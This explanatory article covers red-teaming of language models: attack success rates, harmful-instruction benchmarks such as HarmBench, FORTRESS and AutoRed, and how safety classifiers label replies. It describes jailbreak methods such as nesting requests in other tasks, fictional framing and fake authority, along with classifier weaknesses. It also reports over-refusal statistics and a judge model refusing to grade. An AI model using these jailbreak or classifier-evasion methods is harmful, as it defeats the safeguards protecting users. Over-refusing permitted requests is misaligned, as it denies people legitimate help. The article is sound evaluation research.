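# Red-teaming instructions and binary safety classifiers as a test of unsafe LLM responses

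## What the test consists of and where it came from

A large language model generates text in reply to a user's input, and its developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out where it fails. For language models, one common form is a batch test. A tester sends the model being tested (the target model) a set of requests designed to draw an unsafe reply (red-teaming instructions). A program called a binary safety classifier labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the tester reports the share labelled unsafe, usually called the attack success rate (ASR). The classifier can be anything from a list of phrases to another large language model.

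### One pass through the test

aiXamine, a platform for evaluating language models, runs the test in about its plainest form. It takes a set of unsafe prompts that other researchers published, sends each one to the target model and collects the replies. Llama Guard 3, a model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that Meta tuned for this kind of sorting, then labels each reply Safe or Unsafe. The platform's score is the fraction of Safe labels, so a score of 90% there corresponds to an ASR of 10%. Users also get a separate score for each of 14 categories of harm.

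Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard framework for such tests, write the calculation as a formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ instructions, $f(x_i)$ is the target model's reply to it, and $y$ is the harmful behaviour the tester is trying to draw out. The classifier $c$ returns 1 if it finds that behaviour in the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The ASR is the average of those ones and zeros, so it depends only on the classifier's verdicts, not on whether the replies really were harmful.

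Mazeika and colleagues have the target model choose its most probable next piece of text at every step, so each instruction gets one fixed reply. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming systems, defines the ASR slightly differently, as successful attacks divided by total attempts. The two definitions give the same number when each instruction gets one reply, but they can differ when a tester makes many attempts at the same instruction.

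### What people use it for

The test's most visible use is comparing models. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, compares the results with earlier versions or fixed thresholds, and presents them as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. She adds that regulators have begun to treat such results as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

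Researchers also use the test to compare attacks and defences. Many attacks are jailbreaks, which reword or alter an instruction and are meant to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. To rank attacks, researchers keep the target model and the underlying requests fixed, vary the attack, and compare the resulting ASRs; to rank defences, they keep the attack fixed and vary the defence. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences this way and found that no attack or defence was uniformly effective.

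The third main use is a before-and-after check on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower body of text. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 95 versions of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different fictional character, and tested the model before and after on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public instruction set. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, with larger drops for more villainous characters. In a comparison using ten of the characters, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate by about 22 percentage points for the LLaMA model, 11 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 6 for Gemma-2-9B-it. The paper reports refusal rates, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of an ASR. The share of requests a model doesn't refuse is close to the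 ASR but not identical, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

All of these uses involve comparing numbers, but the researchers who first automated the whole procedure mostly wanted a large collection of failures to examine.

### The 2022 experiment

Before 2022, finding a chatbot's failures required people to write the test questions, read the replies, or do both. This was expensive and left gaps. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not that one. The paper proposes a test in which one language model writes the questions, the target model answers, and a classifier picks out the harmful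 answers.

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, with a written preamble describing it as respectful, polite and inclusive. They also used Gopher to generate the questions. For the classifier, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of human-labelled conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots into offensive remarks. The classifier estimates the probability that the latest remark in a conversation is offensive, and they counted remarks scoring 0.5 or higher as offensive. It classified 84.5% of the remarks in that dataset correctly.

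In the simplest method of getting questions, Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone:" and sampled continuations of the list until they had 500,000 distinct questions. Most were small talk about jobs, family or hobbies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%).

Perez and colleagues then used those results to write harder questions in three ways. They put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those whose replies had scored as most offensive. They fine-tuned the question-writing model on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. They also trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rose with the classifier's score for the reply and a penalty, tried at three strengths, that kept the model near its starting point. For comparison, they used the 2,598 opening questions that people had written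 for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and they scored the same number of questions from each method.

| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Similarity among questions (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, plain prompt | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Gopher, with earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
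| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The chatbot and the classifier are the same in every row, but the share of flagged replies varies more than elevenfold, so the rate reflects the questions at least as much as the chatbot. The last column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions overlap in wording, and shows that the higher rates came with more repetitive questions. Under the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew flagged replies and the model generated little else.

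Results at the low end of that range of penalties call for further caution, because the same classifier supplied the reward during reinforcement learning and did the final scoring. A question-writing model trained this way can raise its score by drawing out offensive replies or by drawing out replies that the classifier mistakes for offensive ones. Mazeika and colleagues later found that several other papers also used one classifier for both purposes, and warned that this can lead to substantial gaming. They recommend scoring with a classifier that the attack never had access to.

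Perez and colleagues found a classifier error when they measured how offensive the generated questions were. The classifier flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies because of a pattern in its training data, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The human adversary always speaks first in that dataset, so remarks in odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to use turn position as a sign of offence. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, moving the question to the second turn, the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

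The procedure can use any rule that returns yes or no in place of a trained classifier, and it can test for harms other than offensiveness. To look for leaked training data, Perez and colleagues checked for 13 consecutive words that also occur in the training text, which flagged 1,709 replies. To look for phone numbers, they used a pattern match, which found one in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with small public models and found similar trends. One classifier flagged 1.67% to 68.91% of a chatbot's replies as offensive, depending on the method used to generate the questions. Another classifier, for sensitive topics such as drugs and religion, flagged 34.5% to 81.31%.

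### From finding failures to measuring a rate

Perez and colleagues used their 18,444 flagged replies to look for patterns in the chatbot's failures. They grouped the questions behind the replies into clusters and found that the chatbot tended to accept bad premises, for example when asked what it would steal if it could escape. They also listed the phrases most associated with an offensive verdict. Through one of these, they found a joke about dyslexia that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training text, where a developer could delete it. Of the top 100 phrases, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset, which is decent evidence that the machine-written questions exposed failures that the paid adversaries had missed.

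A mediocre classifier is good enough for this kind of work, as Perez and colleagues note. If it produces many false positives, it should be used only to surface candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. They considered missed failures the worse problem and suggested lowering the threshold to catch more of them, even though this produces more false positives.

The 2022 paper reports rates of harmful replies, but mainly to rank ways of writing questions. Perez and colleagues also write that if no question draws a harmful reply, that is evidence that the target model poses low risk on the distribution of questions tested.

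Within two years, the attack success rate (ASR) had become the main result. Mazeika and colleagues, who build on the 2022 formulation and one other, use it as their primary measure of an attack. They counted at least nine incompatible evaluation setups in earlier papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the use of red teaming has changed more widely. Red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about a system's weak points, and it still often serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find one good example of bad behaviour. Increasingly, though, people use it to produce rates, and use the rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that one attack is more effective than another.

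This change of aim, from finding failures to measuring how often they occur, makes the classifier's mistakes much more important. Someone searching for failures can read a false alarm in a few seconds and discard it. When the classifier's labels are used to calculate a rate, a false alarm counts as a successful attack and a missed failure counts as a safe reply. The choice of questions matters more too. Someone looking for failures can take questions from anywhere, but a rate applies to a particular instruction set, and a different set would have given a different rate.

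### The classifier's errors in one example

Suppose a tester collects one reply to each of 1,000 instructions, and 100 of the replies are unsafe under the tester's own rule for what counts as harm, applied without mistakes. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 unsafe replies and 45 of the 900 safe ones.

| | Classifier says unsafe | Classifier says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
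| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe replies that the classifier labels unsafe, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe replies that it labels unsafe, which is 45 out of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of replies labelled unsafe that are truly unsafe, which is 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flagged replies are therefore safe, even though the classifier flags only 5% of safe replies, because there are nine times as many safe replies as unsafe ones.

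Overall the classifier is right 935 times in 1,000. That sounds better than it is, since a program that called every reply safe would be right 900 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.935. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the classifier assigned its 125 unsafe and 875 safe labels at random. Both labels would then be unsafe with probability 0.125 × 0.10 and both safe with probability 0.875 × 0.90, which sum to 0.80. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. The program that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0.

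The ASR is the share of instructions for which the classifier reports an unsafe reply. Here that is 125 out of 1,000, so the tester reports 12.5% where the true figure is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, the ASR to expect is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

which in the example is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125. The two kinds of error pull against each other, 20 missed failures against 45 false alarms, and only the difference shows up in the rate. With 20 false alarms instead of 45, the tester would have reported exactly 10%, and one flagged reply in five would still have been a mistake.

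The same arithmetic applies to the 3.7% from 2022. The classifier's 84.5% accuracy was measured on conversations with other chatbots, so we can't use it to work out the error rates on Gopher's replies. But if the TPR was 0.80 and the FPR only 0.02, much better than in the example, the true rate of offensive replies would be about 2.2%, and more than half of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues would still have had nearly 8,700 real failures to study, which is plenty for their purpose, but quoting 3.7% as the chatbot's rate of offensive replies would overstate it by about 70%.

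## How red-teaming instructions are written and selected

The 2022 experiment showed that the test's result depends heavily on the instructions, so they need as much scrutiny as the classifier. To build an instruction set, researchers choose a list of harms, write or generate requests under each, remove duplicates, and check that complying with the remaining requests would be harmful. They also decide whether to send the requests as plain questions or disguise them with a jailbreak.

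### Choosing the harms and writing the requests

Lists of harms often start from AI companies' own rules or from the law. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then wrote the behaviours by hand with that summary as a guide. For *FORTRESS*, a set on national security and public safety from the data company Scale AI, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) tied their categories to US statutes and international treaties. They left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they saw no objective threshold for scoring them automatically. The limits of automatic scoring can therefore affect which harms are included, and FORTRESS results don't cover hacking.

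People or models can write the requests. Ten full-time red teamers wrote the 1,000 requests in Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness*, a set the company retired in January 2025. To keep the test fair, they wrote 91.5% of the requests without testing them on any particular model. If a writer keeps revising a request until one model fails, the finished set will be harder for that model than for others.

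Knight and colleagues accepted some of that unfairness to get harder requests. Their red teamers worked against live models in March and April 2025, spending about a fifth of their effort on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a fifth on models from other developers. The researchers then tested five models that hadn't been used in writing the requests, found broadly similar results, and took this as a sign of minimal bias. I don't think this is strong evidence, because a biased set would make the five outside models look safer than they are, and there is no unbiased score to compare them with.

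Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) needed far more requests than ten people could write, so for *SALAD-Bench* they pooled questions from earlier sets and generated others with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Because of its safety training, that model tended to refuse to write harmful questions, so they first fine-tuned it on about 500 harmful questions and answers. Three language models then sorted the questions into 66 categories, and the researchers kept a category label only when all three agreed. On a random sample, these labels matched human labels 94.3% of the time.

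### Removing duplicates and checking for harm

Pooling old sets brings in many near-copies. Li and colleagues used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could delete questions that matched in meaning as well as in wording. Such filtering matters for sets like AdvBench (2023), where *The AI Safety Illusion* reports similarity scores above 0.9 for over 70% of items.

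The pooled questions also included some that weren't harmful. To save human reading time, Li and colleagues scored every question with a harmfulness model and used a fixed cut-off to decide which were unsafe. This makes a set of 21,000 questions practical, but it means one automatic classifier helps select the questions for a test that another will score.

Mazeika and colleagues considered whether a model's help would add anything to what a person could find with a search engine. A model adds little by describing a procedure that is already in academic papers, but it adds more by comparing several such procedures and picking the one easiest to carry out undetected, because a search engine can't make that comparison. They didn't require every behaviour to meet this standard, since developers may also want their models to refuse requests for material that is easy to find.

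Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, raise two further objections to the older sets. Some developers permit many of the requests, such as those for medical advice or for arguments in favour of extreme political opinions, so a model can follow its developer's rules and still fail the test. Many other requests are dual-use, meaning that a legitimate question would elicit similar information. They cite a request in StrongREJECT, a 2024 set, that becomes acceptable under any developer's rules if one word is deleted, though the answer would still serve the original purpose. A jailbreak that rewords requests heavily can look very effective on such requests without eliciting anything the developer meant to block.

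ClearHarm is limited to requests whose harm is not in dispute. ClearHarm's developers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories of request that a model should always refuse, and chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They then had it draft examples that would be useful only for attack. In their internal testing, many jailbreaks that had seemed very effective on older sets extracted much less help on this one, though their announcement gives no figures. The set is small and narrow. A model's rate of unsafe responses on ClearHarm doesn't show how it handles fraud or harassment, and with only 179 requests, a single reply changes that rate by more than half a percentage point.

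### The main sets compared

| Set | Size | Source of the requests | Coverage and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 behaviours | People and the chatbot Vicuna | One list without subcategories, for comparing attacks and defences |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviours | Researchers, guided by four companies' policies | Seven subject areas, for comparing attacks and defences |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 questions | People | General harms, for testing jailbreaks |
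| SALAD-Bench (2024) | About 21,000 base questions | Earlier sets and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo | 66 categories, for comparing models, attacks and defences |
| ClearHarm (2025) | 179 requests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with researchers choosing the categories | Five kinds of weapon, for finding the most dangerous jailbreaks |
| FORTRESS (2025) | About 1,010 requests, 500 of them public | Expert red teamers | National security and public safety, with a harmless twin for each request |

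Li and colleagues list AdvBench at about 1,100 items, because it holds other material besides the 520 behaviours that testers send as instructions.

Of HarmBench's 510 behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning self-contained requests modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition set. Another 100 are "contextual", meaning that the request refers to an accompanying document, such as a profile of an invented person. A search engine can hardly help with these. A further 100 ask for copyrighted text, which a separate text-matching program checks for, and 110 include an image. The researchers set aside 100 of the 510 for developing attacks and defences, and forbid tuning on the other 410.

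Researchers built the four sets from before 2025 around the weaknesses of earlier models, but some are still in use. Zhao and colleagues measured refusals on AdvBench in 2025, and *RSI Arena*, published in October 2026, includes StrongREJECT and FORTRESS among its benchmarks. Because SALAD-Bench took questions from AdvBench and HarmBench imitated AdvBench, similar results on all three are weaker confirmation than they look.

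### Plain requests and jailbroken ones

A plain request asks for the harmful thing directly, and models now refuse nearly all such requests in the older sets. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight large models from 2024 and earlier on a range of sets. On StrongREJECT's plain questions, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 7.67% (24 of 313 questions) for DeepSeek's chat model. Most of the models were within two percentage points of each other, so these questions are of little use for ranking them.

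Models' ASRs differ more on jailbroken requests, but which model appears safer can depend on the jailbreak method. Diao and colleagues measured an ASR of 74.91% for GPT-4o and 27.95% for Qwen1.5-110B, an open model from Alibaba, on instructions made with ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task. On instructions made with GPTFuzzer, which varies human-written templates, the ASR was 5.51% for GPT-4o and 49.95% for Qwen.

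HarmBench keeps the behaviour and the jailbreak separate. The list of behaviours stays fixed, and each attack method turns it into its own set of instructions, so a tester can report results for plain requests and for each attack separately. The drawback is that testers have to rerun some attacks for every target model.

SALAD-Bench also includes a set of 5,000 jailbroken questions. Li and colleagues sent their 21,000 base questions to a group of models and kept about 4,000 that the models often failed to refuse. They applied several jailbreaks to each, which produced about 240,000 candidates. They then tested these on the models and kept the 5,000 whose replies their classifier most often labelled unsafe. A high attack success rate (ASR) on this subset is therefore partly due to how the questions were selected. The subset can help compare defences on hard cases, but it gives a poor estimate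 of how often a model fails on jailbroken requests in general.

People can also write disguised requests from the start, as they did for FORTRESS and for the retired Scale set. The Scale set mixed direct questions with fictional scenarios, false claims of authority and other tactics. Its requests averaged 290 characters, but Scale Labs found that those of 1,000 to 1,999 characters drew harmful replies most often, probably because an elaborate fictional scenario takes more text.

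### Generating instructions without seeds

Most automatic generators start from seed instructions, which are existing harmful requests that the program rewords or surrounds with new text. The results tend to stay close in meaning to the seeds, so the test is likely to miss any harm that the seeds don't cover. Perez and colleagues worked without seeds in 2022, but their plain prompt produced mostly small talk. AutoRed replaces the seeds with personas, which are short descriptions of people such as engineers or pharmacists. The personas come from a public collection that language models wrote from web text.

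The generator is Mistral Large 2, which follows instructions well and has weaker safety training than its competitors. It writes a batch of harmful requests from the personas' points of view, and six smaller models reply. Llama Guard 2, a predecessor of the guard model in aiXamine, labels each reply safe or unsafe, and each instruction gets one point for every model that gave an unsafe reply. Diao and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict this score, from 0 to 6, from the instruction alone. This "verifier" lets them screen new instructions in bulk without collecting more replies.

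Instructions with a predicted score of 6 went into a Hard set of 820, and those with a score of 5 went into a Medium set of 6,342. The generator rewrites low-scoring instructions, but few of the rewrites score high enough for either set. In one trial with 50,000 instructions that had scored 0, the first round of rewriting produced 135 Hard and 483 Medium instructions, a yield of about 1.2%.

AutoRed's instructions seem more varied than those from seed-based methods. Diao and colleagues measured variety as the average difference in meaning between instructions from the same method. AutoRed's Hard set scored 0.83, while the five seed-based methods they measured ranged from 0.29 (CodeChameleon) to 0.67 (ReNeLLM). The instructions also worked on models that weren't used to select them, with an ASR on the Hard set from 43.54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83.78% for DeepSeek. The variety is limited,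 though, as healthcare, construction and manufacturing account for about 55% of the most successful personas.

In AutoRed's procedure, no person confirms that a full answer to an instruction would do harm. Llama Guard 2 both supplied the labels used to build the verifier and scored the final test, a double use that Mazeika and colleagues warned against. Harmless instructions could therefore have been kept and counted as successes.

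Diao and colleagues also asked the eight large models to judge whether each instruction might lead to unsafe output. All eight recognised more than 99% of StrongREJECT's questions as harmful, but six of them recognised fewer than 20% of AutoRed's Hard instructions. The paper attributes this gap to harmful intent hidden inside professional questions. We would see the same result if many of the instructions were ordinary professional questions, with answers that a pharmacist or a builder could properly use. GPT-4o recognised 70% of the Hard instructions as harmful, which favours the paper's explanation for a good part of the set, but we would need human labels to know how large a part.

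Diao and colleagues also showed that a set can quickly lose its value as a test once developers train on it. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 2,000 Medium instructions paired with refusals, plus 7,000 ordinary ones. Its ASR fell from 70.37% to 0.37% on the Hard set, but only from 44.55% to 19.35% on ReNeLLM's instructions, and it rose slightly on CodeChameleon's, from 2.56% to 3.66%. Most of the improvement on the Hard set was therefore specific to AutoRed's style of request, and a tester who used only that set would have greatly overestimated how much safer the model had become.

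### Why a set needs harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a thread (stop one part of a running computer program), is called over-refusal. If a developer lowers a model's attack success rate (ASR) by making it refuse more requests of every kind, a harmful-only set shows the improvement but not the increase in over-refusal.

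Testing a model on a separate set of harmless requests shows whether it refuses everything. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measures attack success on FORTRESS and on WildJailbreak, a large set of direct and disguised requests, and over-refusal on 2,885 harmless requests from three other sets. This kind of test can miss excessive caution about one subject, because the harmless requests may concern other subjects. Knight and colleagues make this criticism of earlier over-refusal sets, which mostly cover topics like discrimination, violence and fraud, and include few dual-use questions in chemistry or biology.

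FORTRESS pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, written by the same expert. One pair concerns a famous 1950 robbery in Boston. The harmful request asks for a modernised retelling, worded to draw out practical detail about defeating security systems, while the harmless one asks what happened.

### How FORTRESS scores a model

Each harmful request also has its own rubric, a list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular harmful details. Three LLM judges (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority decides. The harm score of a reply is the percentage of questions answered yes, and the average risk score (ARS) is the mean over all $N$ harmful requests:

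$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} v_{ij}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of questions in the rubric for request $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if at least two judges answer yes to question $j$, and 0 otherwise. A reply can count in part, so the ARS is not an attack success rate. An ARS of 20 could mean that one reply in five contained everything on its rubric, or that every reply contained a fifth of it.

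The over-refusal score (ORS) is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Lower is better on both scores, and a model that refused everything would get an ARS of 0 and an ORS of 100. Knight and colleagues found that the panel's verdicts agreed with human ones 89.05% of the time.

These are some of the scores on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, as of September 2025:

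| Model | ARS | ORS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly best on harmful requests, but it also refused about one in five harmless requests (second column), far more than most other models. Models that do better on one score generally do worse on the other, but a model can do better than another on both, as Claude 4 Opus did compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

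The paper's figures differ somewhat from the leaderboard's for the same models. For example, the paper gives an ARS of 14.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.05 for DeepSeek R1. The likely reason is that the paper uses only the 500 public requests. The leaderboard page is inconsistent about whether its scores also include the private requests, but an ORS of 0.49 suggests that they do. That score is hard to get from 500 twins, where each refusal adds 0.2, but it fits about five refusals in 1,010.

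By October 2026, the lowest ARS on the Scale Labs leaderboard had changed to 5.78 ± 1.26. But newer models don't always do better. On Scale Labs' *Fortress* page, Meta's Muse Spark has an ARS of 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, has 20.52, both worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a low ARS is hard to interpret without the ORS.

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) shows the benefit of having both numbers. Adding the model's standard system message, a fixed text placed before the user's request, lowered its ARS from 44.6 to 33.0 and raised its ORS only from 2.6 to 3.6. That looks like a good tradeoff, and testing on harmful requests alone couldn't have shown it. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because the report used GPT-5.6 Luna as the only judge. *RSI Arena* used yet another judge, Mistral Medium 3.5, after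 its first choice refused to grade some harmful replies.

Small differences in ORS are less reliable than small differences in ARS. A rerun of GPT-4.1 mini on the political violence and terrorism requests in Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation code, gave an ARS of 58.5, close to the paper's 59.4. The ORS was 2.3, three times the paper's 0.76, but with 132 twins in that part of the set, this means three refusals instead of one. Detailed breakdowns of the ARS can also rest on few requests. For example, o3's low ARS of 3.57 on illegal weapons comes from nine requests.

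*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the design to 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, each with a harmless twin and a rubric. But adding more pairs won't solve the problem that a request and its twin can differ in style as well as intent. In the robbery example, the harmful version is an elaborate creative request and the harmless one is a plain question. A model that refused all elaborate fictional requests, including harmless ones, could do well on both scores.

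*RefusalBench* (2026) controls for framing in the narrower field of protein design. Its 141 requests form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task and framing stay the same while the biological target changes from benign to borderline to dual-use, so the framing can't explain why a model refuses the dual-use version but answers the benign one. The researchers also checked that the three levels didn't differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level.

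## How a binary safety classifier reaches its verdict

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed method for labelling replies safe or unsafe. Some papers used human readers. The rest used one or more of four kinds of automatic classifier: lists of refusal phrases, moderation classifiers that score text by category of harm, guard models (language models fine-tuned to give a safety verdict), and LLM judges (general language models prompted to give one).

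### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers read only the reply. One judge prompt in Ran and colleagues' collection asks GPT-4 whether a reply is harmful without showing it the question. The wording of a jailbreak can't directly affect such a classifier's verdict, but many replies are unclear on their own. "Yes, the second method would work" could be about removing a stain or poisoning someone.

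Other classifiers read the instruction as well as the response. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the reply is unsafe, so the paper's guard model judges the question and the reply separately. Reading the instruction helps less when a jailbreak hides the request in a long fictional scenario, because the classifier then has to work out what the user wanted.

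The HarmBench classifier reads a plain description of the harmful behaviour together with the reply. The description stays the same whatever the jailbreak, and a reply that is harmful in some unrelated way doesn't count. Mazeika and colleagues tested the second point by pairing each behaviour with harmful replies about other behaviours. Their classifier got 93.4% of these right, while the original Llama Guard, which had no description to check the reply against, got 72.8%.

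Some guard models read only the instruction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, presents a model that judges a request before any chatbot has answered it. Such a model is useful for blocking requests, but it can't be used to measure ASR, because a refusal and a full answer to the same request would get the same verdict. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers that saw only the prompt. Even after fine-tuning on the paper's own data, their precision was 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe.

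### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest classifier searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It labels the reply safe if it finds one and unsafe if it doesn't. The phrases vary from paper to paper. Ran and colleagues reproduce the list of 13 that came with AdvBench, a later list of 28, and another of 7. A reply that declines because the request is "not legal", and uses no other listed phrase, counts as a refusal under the list of 28 but as a successful attack under the list of 13. The lists of 13 and 28 both include "Hello!", so a harmful reply that opens with that greeting is labeled safe.

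Phrase matching searches a response for listed refusal phrases and counts the response as harmful if it finds none. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the AdvBench matcher random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28.2% of them correctly and counted the rest as successful attacks. It was right on 45.2% of replies that began with a refusal and then complied. Changing the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the target model could generate also moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, presumably because a longer reply has more room for a listed phrase. HarmBench fixes this maximum at 512.

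Phrase lists aren't especially good at finding refusals either. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (TPR), with refusals as the positive class. A keyword list scored 71.0 out of 100, and GPT-4 scored 98.1.

Despite all this, phrase matching was the second most common method in Ran and colleagues' review, accounting for 23.1% of uses. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it gave a particular verdict. Some researchers also kept using it so they could compare their results with those of earlier papers.

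Text matching works better when the tester knows the forbidden text in advance. For HarmBench's copyright requests, Mazeika and colleagues cut the protected text into overlapping chunks, convert each chunk to a short numerical fingerprint, and look for similar fingerprints in the reply. This method tolerates small changes in wording and flags a reply only if it contains the protected text.

### Moderation classifiers

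Companies developed moderation classifiers mainly to screen what people post online. OpenAI's moderation service, as Ran and colleagues describe it, returned a score between 0 and 1 for each of 11 categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. It also returned a yes-or-no flag for each category and an overall flag that was set if any category was flagged. Google's Perspective API returns scores for qualities such as toxicity and insult and lets the user choose the threshold. Microsoft's Azure service rates severity from 0 to 6 in each of four categories.

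Many classifiers of this general type end in a small layer that converts the model's internal summary of a text into one number per label. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses such a layer for just two labels, safe and unsafe:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wv + b)$$

Here $v$ is the list of numbers summarising the text, and training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. Softmax rescales the two outputs so that they are positive and sum to 1.

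A service that scores many categories needs a further step to produce one verdict. Inan and colleagues take the highest category score, so a reply with 0.10 for hate, 0.05 for sexual content and 0.62 for violence gets 0.62 overall. They don't check whether that category is the right one, so a reply about fraud that the service wrongly labels as harassment still counts as correctly flagged.

These services do badly on harms outside their categories. Inan and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the trade-off between precision and the TPR across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. On replies about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's service scored 0.060 and Llama Guard scored 0.716. Part of this gap comes from the test setup, because OpenAI's service had no weapons category, while Llama Guard had learned that category from examples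 in the same collection as the test examples.

Classifiers can also miss harmful responses written in a neutral tone, such as a list of steps for committing a crime that reads like an ordinary manual. Ran and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's service often misses successful jailbreaks that contain no overtly harmful language.

### Guard models

Inan and colleagues at Meta made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories.

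For training data, the researchers took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs, and the researchers used three quarters of them for fine-tuning. Some harms have few examples, with 4,292 replies labelled as criminal planning but only 222 as illegal weapons and 96 as self-harm.

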